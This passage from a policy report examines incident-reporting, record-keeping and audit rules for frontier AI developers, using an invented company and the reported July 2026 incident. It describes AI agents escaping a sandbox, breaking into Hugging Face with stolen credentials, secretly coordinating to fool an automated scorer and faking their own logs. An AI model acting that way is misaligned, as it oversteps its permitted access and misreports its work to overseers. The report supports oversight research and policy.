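The retention rules in the three state laws mostly concern redactions. A company that blacks out part of a document it has to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years. Illinois also requires a company to keep the full report of its annual audit "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". It isn't clear whether "a frontier model" means the model the auditor looked at or any frontier model the company still offers. On the second reading, a company couldn't discard any report until five years after it stopped offering frontier models.

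None of the three laws sets a retention period for training logs, raw test results or internal messages. A company that published its safety summaries without redactions could delete the underlying test logs a week later and still satisfy these retention rules. Other laws might require it to keep the logs, for instance if it expected to be sued, but an inspector who arrived a year later could not count on finding them.

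Signatories of the EU's Code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. Article 54 of the AI Act requires a foreign provider's EU representative to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

### Handing it over

Large frontier developers must send all three states a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries may be a state's only regular source of information about models that the public cannot use. They are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer specify that other schedule, while New York and Illinois require the regulator's agreement.

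The duty to summarise "any" assessment is weak, because a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework must describe how the company assesses these risks, which limits its freedom somewhat, but no state sets a minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a duty gives companies an incentive to skip assessments or do them less rigorously.

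Incident reports follow a different timetable. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's deadlines depend on the type of harm.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office |
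| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Main contents | Date, reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement | The same | The same | Chain of events, root cause, corrective measures |

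The states also start the reporting period at different points. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its own investigation ended. In Illinois, it starts once the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York gives the company 72 hours from a "determination" or from such a belief, and a company could argue that the "or" lets it wait for its own determination.

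The short American deadlines are manageable because the reports contain little information. A European report takes much more work, so the Code spreads that work over time. According to Kodama and Chen, a company must send an interim report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Article 52 of the AI Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can therefore learn about some models before they exist.

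In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, which would have made companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. Companies would also have had to report how they protected their models from theft and what their safety tests had found. The proposal carried out an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the proposal never became a final rule.

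### Reconstructing a release decision

An invented example helps show what an inspector would need from these records. A company called Larkspur has a framework that requires extra safeguards before release for any model scoring above 40 per cent on a test of help with making pathogens. On 20 April, a new model scores 46 per cent. Staff decide that the marking was too generous, change the marking rules, and re-mark the same answers on 27 April, which lowers the score to 37 per cent. On 4 May, a committee approves the release without extra safeguards. Larkspur releases the model on 14 May with a transparency report that lists the result as below the threshold.

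The report is accurate but incomplete. An inspector who comes in September must determine whether the second marking was an honest correction or a way to get past the limit. To do that, she needs the following documents, few of which the state laws require Larkspur to create or keep.

| Document | What it would tell her | What the state laws require |
|---|---|---|
| The framework as it stood on 4 May | Whether the 40 per cent limit applied, and who could waive it | Publication; redacted text kept for five years |
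| The training log and an identifier for the tested model | Whether Larkspur released the model it had tested | Nothing specific |
| The model's answers and both sets of marks | Whether 46 really was a mistake | A published summary of results |
| Both sets of marking rules, and messages about the change | Who wanted the change, and why | Nothing specific |
| The risk assessment that went to the committee | Whether its members knew about the 46 | A published summary |
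| The committee's minutes | Who approved the release, and who objected | Nothing specific |
| The release log and later monitoring alerts | Which model and safeguards went live, and how they performed | The release date |

The documents are most useful as evidence if people wrote them at the time of the events. A note written on 21 April about what was wrong with the marking is decent evidence, but the same note would be much weaker if it were written in August, after a journalist had called, because its author would know what needed defending.

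The file also has to be complete. If it held only the marks from 27 April, the model would seem to have passed comfortably. Automatically numbering every test and every marking would help, since the inspector could then see if any were missing.

No person or AI model should be able to alter a record after it is made. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer should store its logs where neither the model nor the team working on it can edit them. It could also send the regulator a daily cryptographic hash of each log, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The regulator could later use the hash to check that the log was the original, without learning anything about its contents.

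Finally, someone reading the record must be able to connect it to a decision and to the person who made it. Larkspur might hold millions of lines of logs, but they would be of little use if the minutes didn't record which result the committee had relied on. If the minutes cite the marking of 27 April and name the official who signed, the inspector knows where to start and whom to interview.

Besides adding storage costs, broad record-keeping duties may lead engineers who expect an inspector to read their messages to write fewer of them and settle awkward questions by phone. A rule limited to test logs, formal assessments and signed decisions would probably discourage candour less than one that tried to capture every conversation.

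### Was the attack on Hugging Face reportable?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, and the events of July 2026 are the best test of that definition so far. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment with no open route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got online by exploiting an unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them. They then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the answers to their test.

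At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) also says that the attack triggered no mandatory report. The definition of a reportable incident has four clauses, and Snow's answer is plainly right for three of them.

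The first clause covers accessing, altering or stealing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. The agents took credentials and got into a database, but nobody was hurt, so the clause does not cover the incident.

The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The statute's list of conduct includes attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, so the attack on Hugging Face was the right kind of conduct, but it fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

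The third clause covers loss of control of a frontier model. Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this clause too applies only if someone is killed or injured.

The fourth clause does not require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena reviewed these conditions in July and concluded that the attack was "arguably" not reportable.

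On deception, they thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and noted that no public account said whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR published its finding about the faked logs in late August, after both that article and the hearing. Faking a log that the developer relies on to monitor its models is hard to describe as anything but deception, so this condition now looks much easier to meet.

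The statute's evaluation exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skill, so Arnold and Llerena think it arguably fell outside the exception. KQED described the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The last condition is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of what it does, and that a break-in with limited financial damage is far less serious than mass injury. One could answer that an unsupervised attack on another company is just what the legislature meant by catastrophic risk. But the developer judges first, in private. If it decides the condition isn't met, it files nothing, and the state has no report showing that the question arose.

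The EU's Code would probably have required a report within five days, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured. However, the model was unreleased, and the AI Act's duties mostly concern models on the European market.

### What new definitions would change

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much the government or the public is likely to learn about the risks from an event. Developers would have to report events that were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if they harmed nobody. The attack on Hugging Face would have met several of these criteria.

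This test is vaguer than the current one, and a company could reasonably ask what counts as "unexpected". Arnold and Llerena therefore want to let an agency refine the categories by regulation and drop some types of event once people understand them. They would also give officials investigative powers, because a date and a short statement leave out nearly everything important about the attack, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen earlier warnings.

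OpenAI has proposed a narrower change. In August 2026, the company asked for SB 53 to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", conduct would qualify even if it hurt no one, and the attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify.

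The proposed wording would not cover other escapes. The day before it disclosed its part in the attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Posting to a public site doesn't obviously compromise anyone's confidential information. The wording would also exclude a model that subverted OpenAI's own controls without affecting another company, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of its internal security controls.

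The monitoring duty may be the more valuable half of the proposal, because every reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows, and a developer that monitors its models poorly knows less. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own testing, so even the 72-hour deadlines would not have started running until OpenAI made that connection. Mission Local adds that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Only records made at the time can settle whether that activity should have prompted a closer look.

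OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and the incoming governor has since promised quick action on incident reporting. For now, the public depends on the company involved or the press to disclose incidents. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

### Does anyone read the reports?

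Arnold and Llerena favour wider reporting, but they take seriously the objection that reports would only be filed away. If the information stays in a state agency with limited authority, they write, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

The statutes partly support the sceptic's view. All three states require officials to review developers' incident reports, but none requires anyone to review the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. California and Illinois restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the clauses that let officials share incident reports with the governor or the federal government don't cover the summaries. Only New York expressly allows its regulator to pass them to other public bodies. A summary describing dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model could therefore stay in a state office in Illinois and never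 reach a federal official who could act on it.

It is also unclear whether the existing duties work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Arnold and Llerena reply that most of a company's cost comes from generating the information, so the state should get more use out of it by sharing it, under confidentiality rules, with people able to judge it. They also want agencies to hire staff with the necessary expertise and to draw on outside auditors. Developers could fund this instead of taxpayers, since New York and Illinois both charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their Acts. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages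 these risks for years.

A report can be useful even if nobody reads it when it arrives. If Larkspur had told a state in May that its model scored 37, an inspector in September could compare that figure with the 46 in the test logs and ask about the difference. The inspector could do this only if Larkspur still had the logs, and so far no American state has required it to keep them.

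## What happens during an on-site audit, and what have outsiders found?

AI has no settled procedure for an on-site audit yet, but the steps follow a natural order. First, the two sides agree on what the audit will cover. The auditor then collects documents, accesses the company's systems, interviews staff, samples records and tests the company's claims. The developer checks a draft for errors, and the auditor publishes whatever the terms allow. Brundage and colleagues propose eight design principles for this work, and OpenAI's agreements with its outside assessors in November 2026 show what happens to such principles in a negotiation.

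### Agreeing the scope and the standard

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. For each, the auditor should check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor should also examine the company as a whole, because a model, the hardware it runs on and the people managing it can each pass a separate check and still be dangerous in combination.

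Developers have so far accepted much narrower audits. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI covers four claims by the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them in full. OpenAI claims that training did not reward models for subverting the controls on them, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These are good claims to audit because evidence could disprove any of them. But they all concern one kind of misconduct by models, so Apollo could confirm all four at a company that protected its models badly against theft.

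A company can use this first step to keep its weakest area out of scope. Fixing the scope at the start may also stop the auditor from following up unexpected findings, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust it as problems emerge. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six-week review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know what access it was refused.

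### Documents, machines and people

The auditor next sends the company a list of the documents she needs. She can easily miss some that she doesn't know exist, so it helps to ask first for an index of every test, risk assessment and release meeting in the period, and to choose from that. A company can also send more than she has time to read, such as forty thousand files the day before the visit.

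Auditors often read sensitive material on the developer's own machines, so that no copies leave the building. OpenAI will give Transluce's staff devices, workspace, computing power and access to a handful of models, including at least one that the public cannot use. They will also be able to read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary protects secrets well, but the auditor then has to trust the system that wrote it. When auditors use the company's machines, the company could also log every file they open and learn what they suspect. The agreement should keep those logs away from the teams under audit.

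How much access an auditor needs to a model depends on what the audit is meant to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, how many queries they could make and how much of a model they could see. Extra queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. But access to the model's internal workings was decisive in catching a developer who had passed off the model's answer to a different question as the real one. Most of the models were tiny compared with frontier systems, so the figures may not apply to those systems. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who doubts the company's honesty should insist on access to the internals, while one who only wants a precise measurement could accept more queries instead.

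Staff often know things that aren't written down, such as which safety test their own team distrusts. Sydney Von Arx, the critic of OpenAI's programme, told NPR that employees help auditors find their blind spots. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may approach freely, and it bars Apollo from publishing information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

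This rule exists because an engineer may be mistaken or may know only part of the story. It works well enough for facts that are documented. But if an engineer mentions that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at weekends, there may be no document showing this, and Apollo can then publish it only if OpenAI confirms it, which would be embarrassing for OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

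### Sampling records and testing claims

No auditor can read everything. Suppose that Larkspur, the invented company that re-marked a failed safety test, ran 2,000 tests in a year and quietly re-marked 20 of them. An auditor who checks 60 tests at random has about a 54 per cent chance of missing all 20. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, she would have to check nearly 280. She is much more likely to catch them if she also pulls every test whose result fell close to a limit or changed after the first marking. She still needs the random sample to estimate how common the problem is across all 2,000.

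Both methods depend on a complete list of tests. If Larkspur compiles the list and leaves out the 20, no sample from it will include them. The auditor therefore also has to take tests she learns about from other sources, such as a message that mentions one, and check whether they are on the list.

She then tests the claims themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming that the company applied its measures correctly, and to protect their criteria from companies that would train their models to meet them. At Larkspur, an auditor could give the model's answers to new markers who knew neither of the earlier scores. She would also need to confirm that the model she was testing was the one Larkspur had released. Because even sound results soon go out of date, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which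 each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change, for instance when the company alters the model.

### Corrections, redactions and publication

The developer should see the draft, because auditors make mistakes and it deserves the chance to correct them. Brundage and colleagues would give it a structured opportunity to correct factual errors while protecting the conclusions from its influence. In practice, the two are hard to separate. When METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If the developer had to submit its corrections in writing, with evidence, and the auditor kept them on file, a regulator could later check whether the company had corrected errors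 or softened the conclusions.

Developers also want time to fix what the auditor found before the report is released. OpenAI included this in the principles for outside assessors that it published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The request is fair, since a report on an open security hole would help attackers. But without a fixed deadline, a company could delay an unwelcome report for as long as the repair took.

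Redaction causes the hardest disputes. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public has least information about. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a finding. Both assessors can explain publicly how the redactions affected their conclusions.

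Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Illinois's Act, by contrast, names nobody to settle such disputes. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. However, it is part of OpenAI's own structure, and no public official is due to see the full text.

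### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented on-site investigation of a frontier developer so far followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, published the results on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment from OpenAI. The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

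On 29 July the two sides agreed that the investigators would ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misconduct. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was the most likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test. The question proved useful, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the hacking tasks in the test were impossible to complete in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

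The agreement focused the investigation on the conduct of OpenAI's models and excluded most of what a regulator would have asked about the company itself. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intruders had got, how the company had investigated the incident or whether its planned remedies would help. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, but the investigators could not pursue what it knew then or whether it should have acted.

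Within those limits, OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They also received transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection would tend to miss agents that had used the board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI added every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

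The investigators then checked whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they could read a little over 90 per cent of that activity. Other auditors should probably copy this check first, because it used one body of evidence to test another and did not rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing was missing.

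The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that had carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either. The investigators therefore could not repeat the incident under different conditions or find out whether the model would have done something worse. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's internal systems and had to request each dataset.

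Because there was so much text, the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI supplied free. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had played a small part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They still judged that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help, and OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send its raw transcripts to a competitor's model.

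Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked out a way to communicate, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas earlier accounts said they were looking for the answers to their test. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part, even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their instructions.

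The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set, in which agents had falsified part of the record. All the falsifications they noticed were small and obvious trials. In these cases, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, never about deceiving people. The investigators could not rule out more skilful falsification, because it would have been harder to spot.

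OpenAI had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. As a safeguard, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important without the text mentioning it. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which would be important to anyone trying to explain the agents' behaviour. In response to OpenAI's comments, the investigators corrected facts and also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

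The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would look for the training that had reinforced the behaviour and judge whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause. METR and Redwood spent six days answering the narrower questions and finished in time for the public debate, four weeks after the agreement.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

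The arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 is more like a posting than an investigation. According to Infobae, six METR researchers are now based at Anthropic, and its staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. The reported terms include no list of approved interviewees, which is the clearest difference from Apollo's position at OpenAI.

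Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews. Those on the middle tier receive more information and, unlike those on the lowest, can publish without asking permission. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, and so far only METR is on it. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

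According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories it defined in advance, and METR may criticise a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. OpenAI had much broader power over the Hugging Face report, since it could remove almost anything not already public.

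The customer data that Anthropic withholds from METR should rarely matter to an audit of catastrophic risk. The legally privileged documents it withholds could matter a good deal, because a company can bring much of the paperwork from an incident investigation under privilege by putting its lawyers in charge. The withheld details of a model's architecture may also matter if a design change makes the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. METR would have to judge the effects of that change without a description of it.

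It is too early to know what the posting will yield. Since the announcement, METR has published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. But it had been reviewing such reports for a year before it had desks at Anthropic, so these two are weak evidence of what the new access adds. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide. A report on those incidents would be a better test, because Anthropic would have most reason to be uncomfortable with it.

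### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November, OpenAI published protocols for its four assessors that cover scope, secure access, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. The terms differ between assessors, and none match METR's terms at Anthropic. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

METR will start its work at OpenAI by looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and can use saved versions of the model from different points in training. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this is more like contract work than assessment. He welcomes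 the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he thinks it falls short of the access Sam Altman promised in September.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside | Six days over three visits, summer 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | Four months | Since October 2026 |
| Subject | Seven questions about one incident | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Four claims about subversion by models | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally |
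| Talking to staff | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Approved staff; OpenAI joins in before others can talk substantively | As a colleague would |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms | Nothing on internal-only models; other non-public information open to redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential evidence; staff remarks need confirmation | Redactions in three narrow categories |

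### A short visit or a long stay

OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to let the outsiders in, so their cases don't show what access required by law would yield. There is no evidence yet from a developer that would have preferred to keep everyone out. Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming and collaborative, but a company forced to cooperate might send a lawyer to every interview and hand over only what the statute required. On the other hand, an inspector with statutory powers would not have needed OpenAI's agreement to ask about the message boards in May.

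A short visit works well for investigating a past event that left records. The questions are specific, the public gets an answer within weeks, and the investigators go back to their own offices. But they depend on what the company shows them. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, they would have had to publish based on the 285 transcripts it had picked. They substantially revised and expanded the report after each return.

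An embedded evaluator has time to learn what normal work looks like, so she can notice when something changes. She can follow a training run, see whether staff object before a release decision instead of reading the minutes afterwards, and check months later whether the company made the repairs it promised. The company would also find it harder to hide problems from her for a year than during a two-day visit. Staff who have come to know her may mention worries that they would never share with a stranger.

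Auditors who spend time inside a company may still miss the files that matter. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warned in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such access brings as much material as an employee receives, and that six people could spend most of their effort keeping up with it.

Eating and working alongside the company's staff can also dull an evaluator's judgement. People who share an office come to share its vocabulary and its views on which risks matter. A shortcut that looked alarming in the first week may seem normal by the twentieth. An evaluator who suggests an improvement that the company adopts will later have to assess her own idea. She may also come to see the company as a future employer. All of this can happen without bad faith, and the published report may not reveal it.

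Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, and disclosure of financial ties. OpenAI's protocols cover both waiting periods and conflicts of interest. Rotating auditors would also help. Krell notes that the examiners inside large banks rotate, but Anthropic has announced no such rule for METR's team.

According to Infobae, the six METR researchers work under enforceable confidentiality agreements that cut them off from the rest of METR's staff. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the colleagues best placed to notice if the six had grown too sympathetic to the company cannot look at the evidence.

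Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access. A regulator could use both. An embedded team could work out where the important records are, and then a second team with the same right to see them could spend a few days checking a sample of the first team's conclusions.

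## How far can a compliance assurance be trusted?

Few people will see the evidence behind an audit of an AI developer. Everyone else has to rely on a signed statement, and its value depends on how much the signatory checked and against what standard. Such statements have a short record in AI, but METR repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assurances about its own models during 2026. METR generally agreed that the risk was low, but it found the evidence for one assurance inadequate. In another case, Anthropic's public report expressed less doubt than the private version.

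### Statements, opinions and safety cases

The simplest assurance is a developer's own statement that it has met its duties. The developer knows the facts better than anyone, but it gains from presenting them favorably, and it can be honestly mistaken. In August 2026, Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap had lasted eleven months without the company noticing.

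Companies tend to be franker when a misleading statement could cost them money. In October, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a planned sale of shares. In it, the company acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every deployment of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports. Investors can sue over a registration statement that omits important facts, so Anthropic had good reason to list its weaknesses. But a regulator can't tell from such a general warning whether the company kept a particular promise.

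In a signed opinion, an outside auditor judges whether the company's statement is true, or whether its conduct meets a standard. The opinion gives no assurance about anything the standard leaves out.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer usually writes the safety case, so it is no more independent than the company's other statements, but critics can see which claims the conclusion depends on.

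Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to this form. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour broadly. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to cause trouble, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reader can see that this would weaken the alignment assessment and can ask whether the other evidence would be enough without it.

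Anthropic itself has written in a research post that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

### How sure is the auditor?

"Reasonable assurance" is the higher of two levels of confidence that financial auditors offer, though it is not absolute. To reach it, an auditor tests the company's internal controls and checks a sample of transactions against outside evidence, such as letters from its banks. She then gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Listed American companies need reasonable assurance for their annual accounts.

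"Limited assurance" takes much less work than "reasonable assurance". The auditor mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit together. She then concludes only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Listed companies' quarterly accounts get this lighter review. Neither term corresponds to a fixed percentage of confidence.

The negative wording is easy to misread. Suppose an auditor gives limited assurance on Larkspur, the invented company that re-marked a test to turn a failing score of 46 into a passing 37. She reads the release report, talks to the head of safety and compares the 37 with the scores of earlier models. She could then truthfully sign a statement that nothing she saw suggested a breach. An auditor seeking reasonable assurance would examine the original answers and marks for a sample of tests. This auditor might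 well find the 46, if Larkspur had kept the file and the sample included that test.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What it requires | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | A particular system probably has the stated properties, if the company was honest and complete |
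| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company | The company's practices, as well as its product, survived some independent checking |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the relevant systems, processes and risks | The findings deserve more confidence, but serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | The company did not mislead the auditor about anything important |

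Under the proposal, frontier developers in general should start at AAL-1, and the leading few should reach AAL-2 soon. The two higher levels are not yet feasible. A company that advertised an "AAL-2 audit" would be describing how thorough the audit was, and that audit might have found serious faults.

The scale also combines depth with breadth, though an audit can have one without the other. METR and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI, for example, went deep into one incident but covered little of the company's safety practices as a whole. A single number would describe that work badly, so readers would learn more from a separate level for each claim.

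### What an Illinois auditor signs

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly will require a large frontier developer's annual auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's framework and transparency duties. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations, including the rationale for them, and recommend any improvements. She must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough power to do the job. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it to certify the results.

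The Act does not define substantial compliance. If Larkspur followed its framework for eleven releases and ignored it for the twelfth, an auditor might call that substantial compliance, even if the twelfth model was the dangerous one. The description of deviations will therefore often be more informative than the verdict.

The Act also does not specify whether audits must provide limited or reasonable assurance. It requires them to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, a full audit under such standards aims at reasonable assurance, which is an argument for holding AI auditors to the same level. But nobody has yet settled the standards for auditing an AI safety framework, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and give the same opinion. Careful readers should therefore start with the audit report's section on methods.

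The Act supports the auditor's work by prohibiting frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The company must have acted both in good faith and reasonably. An executive who sincerely believes that the filters work, but has never asked anyone to test them, is acting in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. A company that tested its filters regularly and still missed a gap would have a much better defence. A favourable audit would strengthen that defence, because relying on an independent expert usually looks reasonable. Companies therefore have some reason to prefer an undemanding auditor.

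The ban applies to developers and does not mention auditors. Someone who knowingly signed a false audit opinion could be held liable only under other law, such as the law of fraud.

### What an audit is worth in court

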